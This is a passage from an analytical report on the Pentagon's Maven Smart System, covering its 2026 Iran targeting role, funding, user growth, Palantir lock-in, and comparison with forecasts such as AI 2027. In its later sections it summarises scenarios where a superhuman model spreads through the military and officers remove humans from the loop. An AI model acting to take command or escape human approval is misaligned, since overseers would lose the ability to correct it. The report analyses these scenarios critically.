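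Local capacity would help a headquarters keep working if an enemy cut its link to the United States, but each site would need its own security, power and technicians. The proposal was still before Congress in September 2026. Until new centres open, the Pentagon must divide its existing secure processors between training new models and answering users' questions.

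## 2026: the Iran war and permanent funding

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, a large air campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven Smart System (MSS) to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

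Neither count comes with a definition of "target", so an airbase could be one target or thirty, and a bunker bombed again a week later might be counted twice. Manson (Bloomberg News, March 2026) and CSIS name Claude as the language model in MSS early in the war, but later accounts disagree about when other models replaced it.

### How much of the pace came from MSS

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. The comparison seems to come from an NGA official in Manson's book who put the old limit at under 100 targets a day. But a daily total depends heavily on how long planners had to prepare. In February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in half an hour after several days of planning.

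American intelligence had years to locate Iran's airbases, missile factories and command posts, which do not move. Much of the first day's list of 1,000 targets was therefore probably ready before 28 February. MSS may well have helped the staff build that list and match each target to a weapon.

The pace after the first day also suggests that MSS did not limit the campaign. If the first day had about 1,000 targets, the other 37 averaged about 320 each, less than a third as many. Commanders may have run short of worthwhile targets, Iranian launchers may have hidden, or the force may have needed time to rest crews and replenish munitions. The same NGA official thought language models had raised the possible rate to 5,000 targets a day, but the campaign averaged about 7 percent of that rate even though MSS had a language model.

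Planning a strike used to take about four hours of work, according to Palantir's Shyam Sankar. At that rate, 13,000 strikes would take 52,000 hours, or about 114 people working 12 hours a day for 38 days. The 2003 targeting cell had more than 2,000 people. So even by Palantir's estimate, the US could probably have planned this campaign by hand if it had assigned enough staff.

This estimate leaves out finding and approving the targets. It also treats all hours as equal, though a missile launcher may move if planning a strike on it takes four hours. MSS probably made the most difference against mobile targets like that, and in letting a smaller staff keep up with the rest. Working out how much of the total MSS accounts for would require knowing how many of the 13,000 targets were on a list before the war.

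Aircraft and munitions mattered at least as much, and Pentagon leaders seem to have worried more about them afterwards. Stanley told the September conference that the department had underestimated how long wars last, and asked whether its supply chains could support "that kind of sustained conflict over months, years". He wants to prepare for wars of 90, 120 and 180 days. At the pace of the Iran campaign, a 180-day war would involve more than 60,000 targets. In the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026), Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, also said recent conflicts showed a pressing need for more munitions.

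### Whether checking kept pace

CSIS argues that MSS can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour because analysts still review the AI's labels and can do so quickly, but it gives no error rates to support this. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets struck does not show how many were correctly identified. If even 1% were misidentified, that would be 130 wrong targets in 38 days.

High speed alone does not show that people skipped the checks. If ten officers had split the average day's 340 targets over a 12-hour shift, each would have had about 21 minutes per target, more than the 45 seconds that one targeting officer said he needed with Maven in 2024. On the first day, they would have had about seven minutes per target.

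Strikes that are politically risky or endanger civilians need a special review, which takes much longer. It took the 18th Airborne Corps two hours at a 2023 exercise. If a tenth of the first day's targets had needed one, the reviews would have taken 200 hours in total, enough to keep eight or nine teams working around the clock that day. Staff could have done many of these reviews before the war, because buildings don't move. But a months-old review can be out of date if, for example, soldiers have left a building and civilians have moved in. MSS records when a sensor last saw each object, which could help staff notice an old entry, but satellite images may not show who now uses the building.

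The Pentagon has made this harder for outsiders to judge. Its spokespeople declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about MSS, citing operational security. "If you're that worried about OPSEC, you wouldn't be showing these videos every day," a former senior defense official told DefenseScoop, referring to videos of the strikes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was posting.

The same former official thought permanent status might change how the military uses MSS. Until now, staff had used it to come up with targets, which they then handed to people for review. They could begin "doing targeting off of it", which the official called "a big deal". If that happened, the review would need its own safeguards inside MSS, because a separate step outside the software would no longer catch mistakes.

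### The memo of 9 March

Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that MSS become a program of record on 9 March, the tenth day of the war. The war probably had little to do with the decision. Around the same time, the Pentagon published its fiscal 2027 budget request, which included a large increase for MSS, and such requests take months to prepare. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that she had expected the move because of the earlier contract increases.

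Feinberg's reason was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's long-running plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services. He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be the cornerstone of that plan. His four-page memo set almost two dozen tasks, of which the main ones were these:

- NGA would hand the administration and oversight of MSS to a program office in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) within 30 days.
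- The undersecretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, would take over from NGA the job of authorising MSS and its commercial cloud to run on Pentagon networks.
- The Army would handle all MSS contracts under its existing enterprise agreement, DefenseScoop reported. (That agreement with Palantir dates from July 2025 and is worth up to $10 billion.)
- MSS would become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September.

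The 30 days ended on 8 April, so the Pentagon was due to change who ran MSS while forces were using it against Iran. Northern Command told DefenseScoop that it expected no disruption, and Transportation Command had no concerns. Central Command, which was fighting the war, referred the question to the Pentagon.

The second task puts the people who want MSS to spread quickly close to the people who decide whether it is secure enough. NGA had also held both roles, but MSS is now much larger. A former senior defense official suspected that the rush had left security flaws in the system and asked how the Pentagon knew it was as secure as it should be.

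NGA's computer-vision work was already a program of record, and Manson told DefenseScoop that nothing would change for it "in theory" but that she planned to check.

The memo left open the possibility that MSS would change owners again soon after leaving NGA. Michael had to write a plan for speeding up CJADC2 and consider both a single manager reporting directly to the department's leaders and a new program office that could take over MSS. Earlier in the year, Pentagon leaders had proposed an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would combine MSS with another CDAO product, Edge Data Mesh, in a new "Enterprise C2 Suite", DefenseScoop reported.

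### Did the Pentagon meet the September deadline?

There is little good evidence that it did. In early August, eight weeks before the deadline, a Pentagon official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" for command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), which suggests that basic decisions about the program remained open. On 22 September, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had directed.

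Prior (2026), in *Palantir Technologies*, wrote on 8 October that the Pentagon had designated MSS a program of record. The article, written for investors, gives no date or source for the designation. It may be repeating the news from March, when several outlets reported Feinberg's order as if the change had already happened. Feinberg had also allowed Michael's office to move the dates if a task would hurt delivery of MSS to its users, so the Pentagon could miss the September deadline without breaking the memo's terms.

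Some of the work had been done by August, when CDAO had a program director for MSS, Colonel Molly Solsbury. She had been a director of Project Ridgway, the 18th Airborne Corps's data effort, so she is presumably the officer who complained in 2021 that brigade staffs hoarded data. Sources told DefenseScoop that she was also steering work related to the proposed command-and-control office. They cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed very little progress in moving from scattered deployments to full-scale use in the combatant commands. An official would not say whether every command could get the latest technology through MSS, although every command had been using MSS in some form since at least March.

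### An eightfold increase in the budget

The Pentagon's planned budget line for MSS, Mission Command Applications, pays for licences on several networks, engineers who connect new data sources, and cloud computing. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) gives the amounts.

| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $103 million | Planned spending |
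| 2026 | Over $240 million | Planned spending |
| 2027 | Over $2 billion | Request to Congress |
| 2028 to 2031 | Over $1.9 billion each year | Planned requests |

Budget officials said the increase in 2027 came from MSS moving from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record. More than $1.5 billion of that year's money would go toward widening access to MSS. Another $60 million would pay for a browser-based command centre for troops near the front who have poor connections.

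The better-known figure of $2.3 billion covers both MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles. *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists that sum within a $58.5 billion request for AI and CJADC2. The $2.3 billion presumably overlaps with the Mission Command Applications money, so the two should not be added together. The Pentagon wants far more, $46 billion, for AI Arsenal, its plan for government-owned data centres.

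The $1.5 billion for a single year exceeds the entire ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion on the Pentagon's main MSS contract, which runs through 2029. This may be one reason Feinberg moved the contracts to the Army's larger agreement. If Congress approved everything in the table, the program would receive at least $9.6 billion between 2027 and 2031, though some of this would go to cloud providers and companies other than Palantir.

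### What Congress did with the request

By the summer of 2026 several committees had acted on the defense budget, but Congress had not passed it. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense bill 34 to 27 on 24 June. House appropriators recommended $9.2 billion less for procurement and $2.2 billion more for research and development than requested, Defense One reported in August. Senate appropriators had not yet released a bill.

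The two armed services committees had also proposed changes to the request in their bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress had passed neither that bill nor the appropriations bill when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request in mid-2026. The committees' totals do not show how much any of them would give MSS.

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. In a report released in November, the Coast Guard was still calling for "enactment of the President's budget request" for that year. The Coast Guard is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is funded through a different bill than the Pentagon, so its report is only weak evidence that defense funding was also still pending.

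A long delay would matter more for MSS than the one in 2022 did for Maven's transfer. A continuing resolution would generally hold Mission Command Applications to its 2026 funding level, about an eighth of the request. MSS would keep running because the 2026 money already supported it, but the Pentagon would have to postpone the planned expansion or pay for it from other funds. The Pentagon could then meet every administrative condition for a program of record without securing the stable funding that was Feinberg's main reason for creating one.

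### From targets to spare parts

Stanley said in September that the military was already "really good" at the tactical uses of its data, and that his job now included logistics. He wants to track supplies back to manufacturers, before the government owns them. According to Edwards, the war had shown that the department needed a clearer view of its munitions stocks. Stanley was also extending MSS to modelling and simulation, and to tracking force locations, as part of what he called "horizontal integration" across the department's directorates.

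This is a natural use of a shared data model. If MSS already stores which aircraft can reach a target, adding the number of missiles left at each aircraft's base lets a planner avoid proposing a strike that would use up the last of them. Budget staff could use the same records to estimate what replacements will cost. But someone at each depot has to keep the records accurate, because the counts don't come from camera images that a computer-vision model could check.

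The Army gave Palantir a separate $48.1 million contract that month for software to manage ammunition. Terrill (2026), in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*, does not tie the award to MSS, so the contract is better evidence of Palantir's spread than of MSS's.

Stanley's claim that MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems may mean only that users no longer open them. In his March demonstration, he described eight or nine systems that decision-makers used to look at every day and that MSS brought together on one screen. The Pentagon may still have to maintain the databases underneath, because MSS gets its data from such sources. MSS saves staff time either way, but it saves the cost of an older system only if the Pentagon can switch that system off.

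Interest in MSS has also spread beyond the Defense Department. Harper (2026) reports in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard’s November plan proposed using MSS and other tools to combine sensor data, intelligence and reports from its crews. The Coast Guard is also developing Coastal Sentinel, a network to link its existing sensors, and plans to start in San Diego in fiscal 2027. The plan shows that the Coast Guard wants MSS, but getting a licence and training crews could take much longer, as the Marine Corps found.

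In the same month, CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. The announcement carried by Newsroom America mentions a new logo, web domain and social media channels, but no new powers or staff. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. Forecasters normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the office's name is not evidence that the Pentagon has such a system.

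### Depending on one vendor

As MSS takes on more functions, it gets harder for the Pentagon to leave Palantir. The former senior official who spoke to DefenseScoop said that if Palantir made MSS "the platform of platforms" for command and control, it "would lock them in for a decade". Burger said a program of record was as permanent as a program could get in the department. She also wanted closer scrutiny of the personal ties between Palantir's leaders and the administration, pointing out that the company's chairman, Peter Thiel, is close to the vice president.

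According to the Pentagon's budget documents, Mission Command Applications would pay other companies to develop applications for MSS and would maintain a shared system for building and releasing them. Vincent reported that a Marine Corps message in October described MSS as "government-owned, contractor-operated" and its data and interfaces as the department's own. "Government-owned" is hard to reconcile with Palantir's ownership of its core software. Owning the data and interfaces would still help the department, because a new supplier could connect to the same sources without Palantir's permission.

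Opening MSS to other companies increases competition among application makers, but it may make the platform itself harder to replace. If thirty companies build tools that run only on MSS, the Pentagon would have to persuade all thirty to rebuild them before it could switch platforms.

CSIS quotes Michael promising that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model", referring to language models. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months partly because users reached it through Palantir's software, which could send their requests to another model. There is no similar layer between users and Palantir. To make switching realistic, the Pentagon would have to run a second platform beside MSS on the classified networks, with its own data connections and enough trained people, and paying for both would be expensive.

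Some senators want to address this by law. The *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office describes a provision, based on a bill by Warren and Senator Eric Schmitt, that would require competition when the Pentagon buys AI and cloud services. The provision would also favour technology from several vendors and promote systems that work together. Its effect on MSS would depend on whether new orders under the Army's existing agreement counted as new purchases.

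Probasco has nearly the opposite worry. She told DefenseScoop that becoming a program of record might "squash the innovation" that made MSS popular. More competition and more formal testing could delay useful new features. That risk seems worth taking for the parts of MSS that help choose targets, but it is harder to justify for a tool that counts trucks.

The Pentagon also has to decide what MSS should achieve. According to CSIS, GAO found in April 2025 that the department lacked a framework for guiding CJADC2 and had not set goals for tracking its progress. Feinberg in effect answered this kind of criticism with organisational changes, including a program office, a possible single manager and "clear lines of accountability". The former official who warned about lock-in supported a single manager because it would force decisions about priorities. But a manager also needs measures of progress,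 such as how long a command takes to connect a new sensor or how often its staff reject a wrong detection. When DefenseScoop asked in August how far CJADC2 had got in the commands, a Pentagon official listed the programs that CDAO was running.

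## How long each step took, and what scenario forecasts assume

Maven took 7 months to reach the field and more than nine years to reach 100,000 users, so a forecaster could use the program to defend almost any single adoption lag between the two. The table gives the time since the founding memo of 26 April 2017, rounded to the nearest month.

| Milestone | Date | Months since founding | Months since previous row |
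|---|---|---|---|
| Founding memo | April 2017 | 0 | |
| First field use of computer vision | December 2017 | 7 | 7 |
| First pilot version of MSS | Late 2018 or 2019 | 20 to 32 | 13 to 25 |
| First live fire at a practice target found by AI | December 2020 | 44 | 12 to 24 |
| First use in war, passing possible targets to Ukraine | Spring 2022 | About 60 | About 16 |
| NGA Maven becomes a program of record | November 2023 | 78 | About 18 |
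| First American strikes that officials linked to Maven | February 2024 | 81 | 3 |
| First MSS contract for thousands of users | May 2024 | 85 | 4 |
| 20,000 active users (NGA Maven) | May 2025 | 97 | 12 |
| Start of the Iran campaign | February 2026 | 106 | 9 |
| MSS in use in every combatant command | By March 2026 | 107 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 users | September 2026 | 113 | 6 |
| Deadline for MSS to become a program of record | September 2026 | 113 | 0 |

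The March 2026 row gives the date when Bloomberg Government reported that every command was using MSS, though some had clearly started long before. The last row is a deadline, and there is little evidence that the Pentagon met it.

Maven took 85 months from its founding memo to get a contract for thousands of users, and another 28 to reach 100,000 users. About four-fifths of those users joined in the last 16 months, if the counts are comparable. Counting from the first pilot version of MSS instead, the total is 81 to 93 months, or roughly seven to eight years.

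The steps in the last column overlapped, so a future program would not have to go through them one after another. The 18th Airborne Corps was running its exercises while NGA prepared to take over the imagery work, and the war in Ukraine began while both were under way. Shortening a step shortens the total only if that step was delaying something else. The February 2024 strikes, for example, would still have happened that month if NGA Maven had become a program of record a year earlier.

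### How fast the number of users grew

If a user base multiplies by the same factor every month, its doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

where N₁ and N₂ are two counts of users and t is the number of months between them.

In May 2025, DefenseScoop reported NGA's count of more than 20,000 active users, and the agency's director said the number had more than doubled since January. Harper quotes James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying that about 50,000 people were using Maven in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The growth over the eight months from May to January implies a doubling time of about 6 months (8 × 0.693 / 0.916).

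| Period | Users at start and end | Length in months | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | Under 10,000 to 20,000 | 4 | Under 4 |
| May 2025 to January 2026 | 20,000 to 50,000 | 8 | 6.1 |
| January to September 2026 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 8 | 8.0 |
| May 2025 to September 2026 | 20,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 6.9 |

Palantir claims that the user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. Starting from 20,000 in May 2025, that rate gives about 50,000 in January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure almost exactly, and about 127,000 in September. Mazol's "over 100,000" for September could mean 105,000 or 125,000, so by then the claim was either about right or up to a fifth too high. CSIS used Palantir's claim to estimate 80,000 users in the spring of 2026. That was also a little high, since doubling every eight months from 50,000 in January gives about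 71,000 in May.

Mazol linked the growth to the Iran war, saying that MSS had 50,000 users in January, then the campaign began, "and now we're up to over 100,000". The war surely brought in people who would otherwise have waited. New users rose from about 3,750 a month to about 6,250, but the user base took longer to double in the period that includes the war than in the eight months before it. Percentage growth might have slowed more without the war, because the headquarters staff with the most obvious need for MSS presumably got it first. Mazol said the Pentagon was now also extending it to the National Guard Bureau.

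A figure of about 25,000 users, published in March 2026, also doesn't fit the other counts. It is half of what Mazol gave for January, and if it were right, the user base would have had to double every three months to reach 100,000 by September. The figure was probably old, since a user base doubling every six months would have passed 25,000 in July 2025. It could also have been a current count of something narrower, such as people who had logged in that week.

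### Who counts as a user

NGA's "active users" cannot be the same as accounts. Central Command alone had 13,000 MSS accounts in August 2024, while NGA's figures imply fewer than about 10,000 active users across all commands in January 2025. Mazol's figures could count either accounts or active users.

If he was counting accounts, much of the apparent fivefold increase since May 2025 could come from a change of definition. At Central Command in 2024, 19 percent of account holders were regular users. The same share of 100,000 accounts would be 19,000 people, slightly fewer than the 20,000 active users of May 2025. This estimate is too low, because the Marine Corps, which bought its service-wide licence only in August 2025, had about 5,500 monthly users by the summer of 2026.

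Counting accounts alone also gives a slower rate. Growth from Central Command's 13,000 accounts in August 2024 to 100,000 took 25 months, a doubling time of about 8.5 months. The true doubling time must be longer, because the starting number leaves out accounts at other commands. So Palantir's claim of doubling every six months for two years could be true of active users, but probably not of accounts.

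A forecaster also needs to know the size of the department. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, puts it at 3 million people, so 100,000 users are about one in thirty. Many of the rest repair engines or treat patients and would have little use for a targeting map. A better denominator would be the number of people who plan or direct operations, which the Pentagon hasn't published.

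The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article is about the Pentagon making ChatGPT and Grok available to all 3 million of its people through GenAI.mil, which, as Croxton notes, already had Google's Gemini. A decision like that can take access from nothing to the whole department without changing how any headquarters plans a strike. In a scenario forecast, "the military adopts AI" could mean this kind of access, MSS, or a weapon that fires without human approval, and the lags for the three are largely unrelated.

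### What *AI 2027* assumes about the military

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario with dated military steps, describes month by month how AI might become far more capable than people. Its leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose models are called Agent-1 to Agent-5. Most of the story is about AI speeding up AI research, and the Pentagon appears only occasionally.

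| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon contracts directly with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement make integration slow |
| January 2027 | A small circle that includes some Pentagon officials knows what the unreleased Agent-2 can do |
| February 2027 | The Pentagon sees Agent-2 as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare |
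| August 2027 | The president wonders whether it is safe to put AI into military command-and-control networks |
| December 2027 | Military leaders can talk directly to Agent-5, with separate copies on secure sites for classified work |
| 2028 | Senior officers accept taking humans out of the loop, and Agent-5 spreads through the military and the arms industry |

The last two rows come from the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing, not the one in which it slows down. In the racing ending, government officials deploy the AI "aggressively throughout the military" because it does so well on tests and they fear losing to China.

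*AI 2027* expresses less confidence about the contracting than about most of its story. A note in the PDF version specifies an other transaction agreement, a type of deal that avoids many of the normal purchasing rules, but says the authors are "not at all confident" that this is the likeliest arrangement. The scenario also allows that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes, so a military date that turns out a year late would not count heavily against it.

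In the scenario, military leaders consult a superhuman AI about a year after the Pentagon's first direct contracts. OpenBrain deploys that AI, Agent-5, internally in November 2027, and the leaders start using it in December. By about mid-2028, when the chapter is set, officers are giving up human control of at least some decisions, some 18 months after the contracts and seven or eight months after Agent-5 was first deployed.

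Real contracting has moved faster than the scenario assumed. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had contributed to the original timelines, notes in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. FutureSearch treats the scenario's passage on contracting as a prediction for early 2026, but the passage describes late 2026, so the Pentagon was more than a year ahead. US forces had also used Claude in an operation by January 2026. The scenario was wrong about relations between the government and its AI supplier, at least for Anthropic, the first company to reach the classified networks. In the scenario, OpenBrain and the White House stay on good terms until late 2027, but in February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, its only supplier of language models on classified networks, a supply-chain risk.

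### How the authors have revised it

The AI Futures Project has since compared its scenario with actual events, mostly on AI progress. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. By the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised that estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

If the military steps slip along with everything else, at 75 percent of the original pace from April 2025, the December 2027 step moves to about November 2028 and the mid-2028 step to about mid-2029. This calculation applies the laboratories' slowdown to the Pentagon, and there is no good reason to expect both to slow by the same factor, since contracting ran ahead of schedule while AI progress ran behind.

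The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes two other points that matter more for the military than the percentages. First, its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, deliberately leaving out delays caused by government intervention, so a slow Pentagon is no evidence against the forecast dates for AI itself. Second, as far as the team could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario had it doing in mid-2026. Fear of China persuades the generals in the 2028 chapter, so a less intense or later race would weaken one of the scenario's main reasons for fast military adoption.

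Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research had moved to the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The original AI 2027 story had superhuman AI researchers arriving in August 2027.

The same team, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, which *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a wish list, so its dates don't show how quickly the team expects armed forces to adopt AI.

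### Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the knowledge work people do, could arrive as soon as 2027, and that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in Lawfare). He also predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, according to the chapter summaries reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*.

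Aschenbrenner's military timetable is much vaguer than the one in *AI 2027*, because it dates the government's involvement but not any unit's use of the result. His argument still needs an assumption about how long adoption takes. Suppose one country reaches superintelligence a year before its rival. If its armed forces need six months to field what the AI designs, they have six months of usable advantage. If they need three years, the rival may have superintelligence long before the first country can use its lead in battle. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore depends on fielding being fast compared with the lead, or on the lead growing once a country has it.

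### The slow-diffusion view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread more like earlier general technologies, at a speed set largely by how fast people and institutions can change. They and Rishi Bommasani restated this view in the essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026, seven weeks after Mazol gave his latest user count. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in organisations than on capability.

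The disagreement with the *AI 2027* team is narrower than it looks. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and co-authors from both camps agreed, among other things, that AI should be kept from controlling critical systems autonomously. *AI 2027* also takes slow institutions into account. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that the scenario avoids most real-world bottlenecks by keeping the early progress inside data centres until "full superintelligences get unleashed on a normal human world." In the scenario, AI is therefore already far better than people at persuasion before anyone has to persuade an institution such as an artillery brigade.

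The main question is whether institutions that took years to adopt a weak AI would also take years to adopt a very strong one. Maven can show which steps in the scenarios don't match what the Pentagon has done so far, but it can't answer that question, because nobody has tried to adopt a very strong AI.

### Nine years from pilot to mass use

Treated as one long process, Maven's adoption casts doubt on the 2028 chapter of *AI 2027*. If a frontier model took 113 months to go from a first direct contract to mass use, the July 2025 contract would lead to mass use in December 2034. That pace would also make Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage doubtful, since hardly anyone expects a country to hold a nine-year lead in AI.

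The December 2027 step fits Maven's timeline much better. Giving a few dozen generals access to an AI adviser is closer to first field use than to mass use, and Maven reached first field use in 7 months, with six people at the start and models that mistook trees for people. A scenario can therefore assume that the Pentagon adopts AI slowly overall and still have some very senior officers using the newest model.

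The nine years support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations set the pace of adoption more than capability does, though less strongly than they first appear to. Between 2017 and 2022, capability was often the problem. Even a perfectly organised headquarters would have had good reason to wait when detection scores in the Ukrainian snow were 10 to 30 percent. The years after 2022 are a better test of their view, because the software was by then good enough for commanders to want it, and training, accounts and local procedures made up more of the delay.

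### Doubling in months

Once the Pentagon had a production contract and a war, the number of users doubled about every seven months. If it keeps doubling every six to eight months from 100,000 in September 2026, MSS would have between about 600,000 and 1.1 million users by the middle of 2028, or a fifth to two-fifths of the department. All 3 million people in the department would have it between early and late 2029.

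The growth will almost certainly level off before then, as it does for any product once the people who need it have it. Still, the calculation shows that wide access by 2028 or 2029 would not require anything extraordinary. *AI 2027* describes people across the military choosing from a growing range of AI products at the end of 2027, and Maven's recent growth makes that level of access fairly believable.

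It gives much less support to the next step, taking humans out of the loop. That requires someone with authority to decide that a person no longer has to approve a class of decisions. MSS could grow from 100,000 users to a million with more licences, servers and training courses, without bringing that decision any closer.

The growth figures are evidence against the slow-diffusion view, but they don't refute it. A tool that reaches one in thirty employees after nine years, several of them with strong backing from senior leaders, has not spread quickly. And if most of the new users seldom open their accounts, the doubling in users mainly reflects how fast the Pentagon can issue licences, which was not considered the main obstacle to adoption.

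### A new model on an existing platform

The shortest lags in Maven's history were for adding new language models to existing software. Claude went from classified hosting to its first reported use in an operation in 14 months, and replacing it in MSS seems to have taken three to five months.

The time it takes to replace a model is the right comparison for much of what *AI 2027* describes. By late 2027 OpenBrain already has a Pentagon contract, and its staff have had security clearances since the summer, so a good part of the slow work is done before Agent-5 exists. The scenario allows one month between Agent-5's internal deployment and its use by military leaders. That is still too short compared with three to five months for a replacement, but not absurdly so, because a few dozen users don't need the thousands of tested workflows that made Claude hard to remove.

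The secure sites for classified copies are a bigger problem, because the Pentagon was already short of secure computing in September 2026. Agent-5 would presumably need a great many processors, and the scenario requires enough of them on accredited sites by December 2027. A company with OpenBrain's money might, however, build those sites faster than the government could.

Replacing one model with another also leaves the user's authority unchanged. Claude answered questions and drafted text, and its successors in MSS do the same for the same people under the same rules. Agent-5's step in 2028 would change those rules. The three to five months are a fair estimate of how soon a better adviser could arrive, but not of how soon an adviser could be given command.

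### Why the next program could move faster

The strongest reason to expect shorter lags is that the Pentagon spent much of the nine years acquiring things it now has. Maven's founders needed labelled video, computing clusters, a data model that several services could share, and permission to run on secret networks. The next application can start inside MSS with most of that in place. The Marine Corps and NATO had the software on all their intended networks, or fully accredited, within 15 months of signing, and neither started with a Maven team of its own.

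The technology also adapts far more easily to new tasks. In 2017 a model needed thousands of new examples before it could recognise another kind of vehicle. A language model can read a logistics report without further training, so a staff can find out in an afternoon whether it is useful.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the conference that Croxton covered that other transaction agreements and online marketplaces had cut the time needed to select vendors "from months to single-digit days". *AI 2027* therefore made a reasonable guess about the type of contract. Stanley's office is trying out AI to draft contracts, in which he says about 90 percent of the language is standard, and to speed up permission to test and operate software on the department's networks. He called those permissions a bottleneck that is very hard to get around.

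How much could AI take off the 18 months that can still pass between a call for proposals and permission to run on a network? Only the part that is work an AI can do. If a share f of a process goes s times faster, the new length is

T × (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a third of the 18 months is engineering and documentation. If AI makes that work four times faster, the process takes 13.5 months. Even if the work took no time, the process would still take 12. Four is the average coding speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in an April 2026 survey, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, though Kokotajlo's own estimate for present-day AI companies is nearer two. The one-third share is a guess. If it were two-thirds, the same speed-up would cut the process to 9 months, so the result depends a good deal on how much of the 18 months people spend working rather than waiting for each other.

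CSIS raises the possibility that coding agents already write or test parts of Maven Smart System, but neither the government nor its suppliers have said so explicitly. CSIS also quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, comparing Claude and OpenAI's Codex as coding tools.

Political pressure also favors a shorter lag. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a White House that wants to "aggressively adopt" AI throughout the military and a Pentagon under orders to become an "AI-first" force. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that the Trump administration may further weaken the Biden administration's rules for managing AI risk. Fewer checks would shorten the lag but also raise the chance of a failure bad enough to lengthen it again. The March 2026 memo on MSS favors a longer lag, since permanent status is meant to bring rigorous standards for testing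 and evaluation, which take time (Bloomberg, 2026).

### Why the next program could move slower

Maven is a poor guide to how fast the military usually adopts AI, because it is famous for having worked. By Manson's count, the Pentagon had some 800 other AI projects. A forecaster who averaged all of them would get a much longer lag and find that many never entered use. One deputy secretary founded Maven, another made it permanent, and a general brought it from the 18th Airborne Corps to Central Command. Several wars also gave the military reasons to use it. A system for scheduling ship repairs, for example, will have none of these advantages.

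That objection is weaker against *AI 2027*. Agent-5 would be a flagship too, since the scenario is about the most important technology in the world and a president who follows it closely. The selection problem is worse for estimating when AI will reach the whole department, including offices that get little attention in Washington.

The Carnegie Endowment sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing and evaluation, integration, and oversight. Maven ran into most of them. Better AI would help directly with the technical problems and much of the integration, and it might help with testing and paperwork. It probably would not have stopped Congress from passing a late budget in 2022 or settled the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. That quarrel temporarily reversed adoption,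 as engineers spent months removing a working model from classified systems. A more capable model might make such fights worse, because both sides would have more to lose.

The most serious gap is in delegated authority. MSS proposes targets and weapons, and people approve them. In the 113 months to September 2026, officials announced no step that let the software decide without a person's approval, so Maven's record provides no lag for that milestone. Statisticians call this a censored observation, because the step could take longer than 113 months or never happen, and the data don't show which.

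That doesn't prove there was great resistance, however, because nobody has shown that the Pentagon tried to hand over such decisions and failed. For most of those years the models were too unreliable for that to be a sensible proposal, and a person who accepts detections in quick succession is already handing part of the decision to the software in practice. If the software became plainly better than the people checking it, and an enemy seemed about to remove its own people from the loop, the formal change could take one signature. Central Command's experience in October 2023 mildly supports this view, because the command moved from exercises to real operations almost at once when it had to. But it had spent the previous year practising with the tool, and the rules for using it didn't change when the fighting started.

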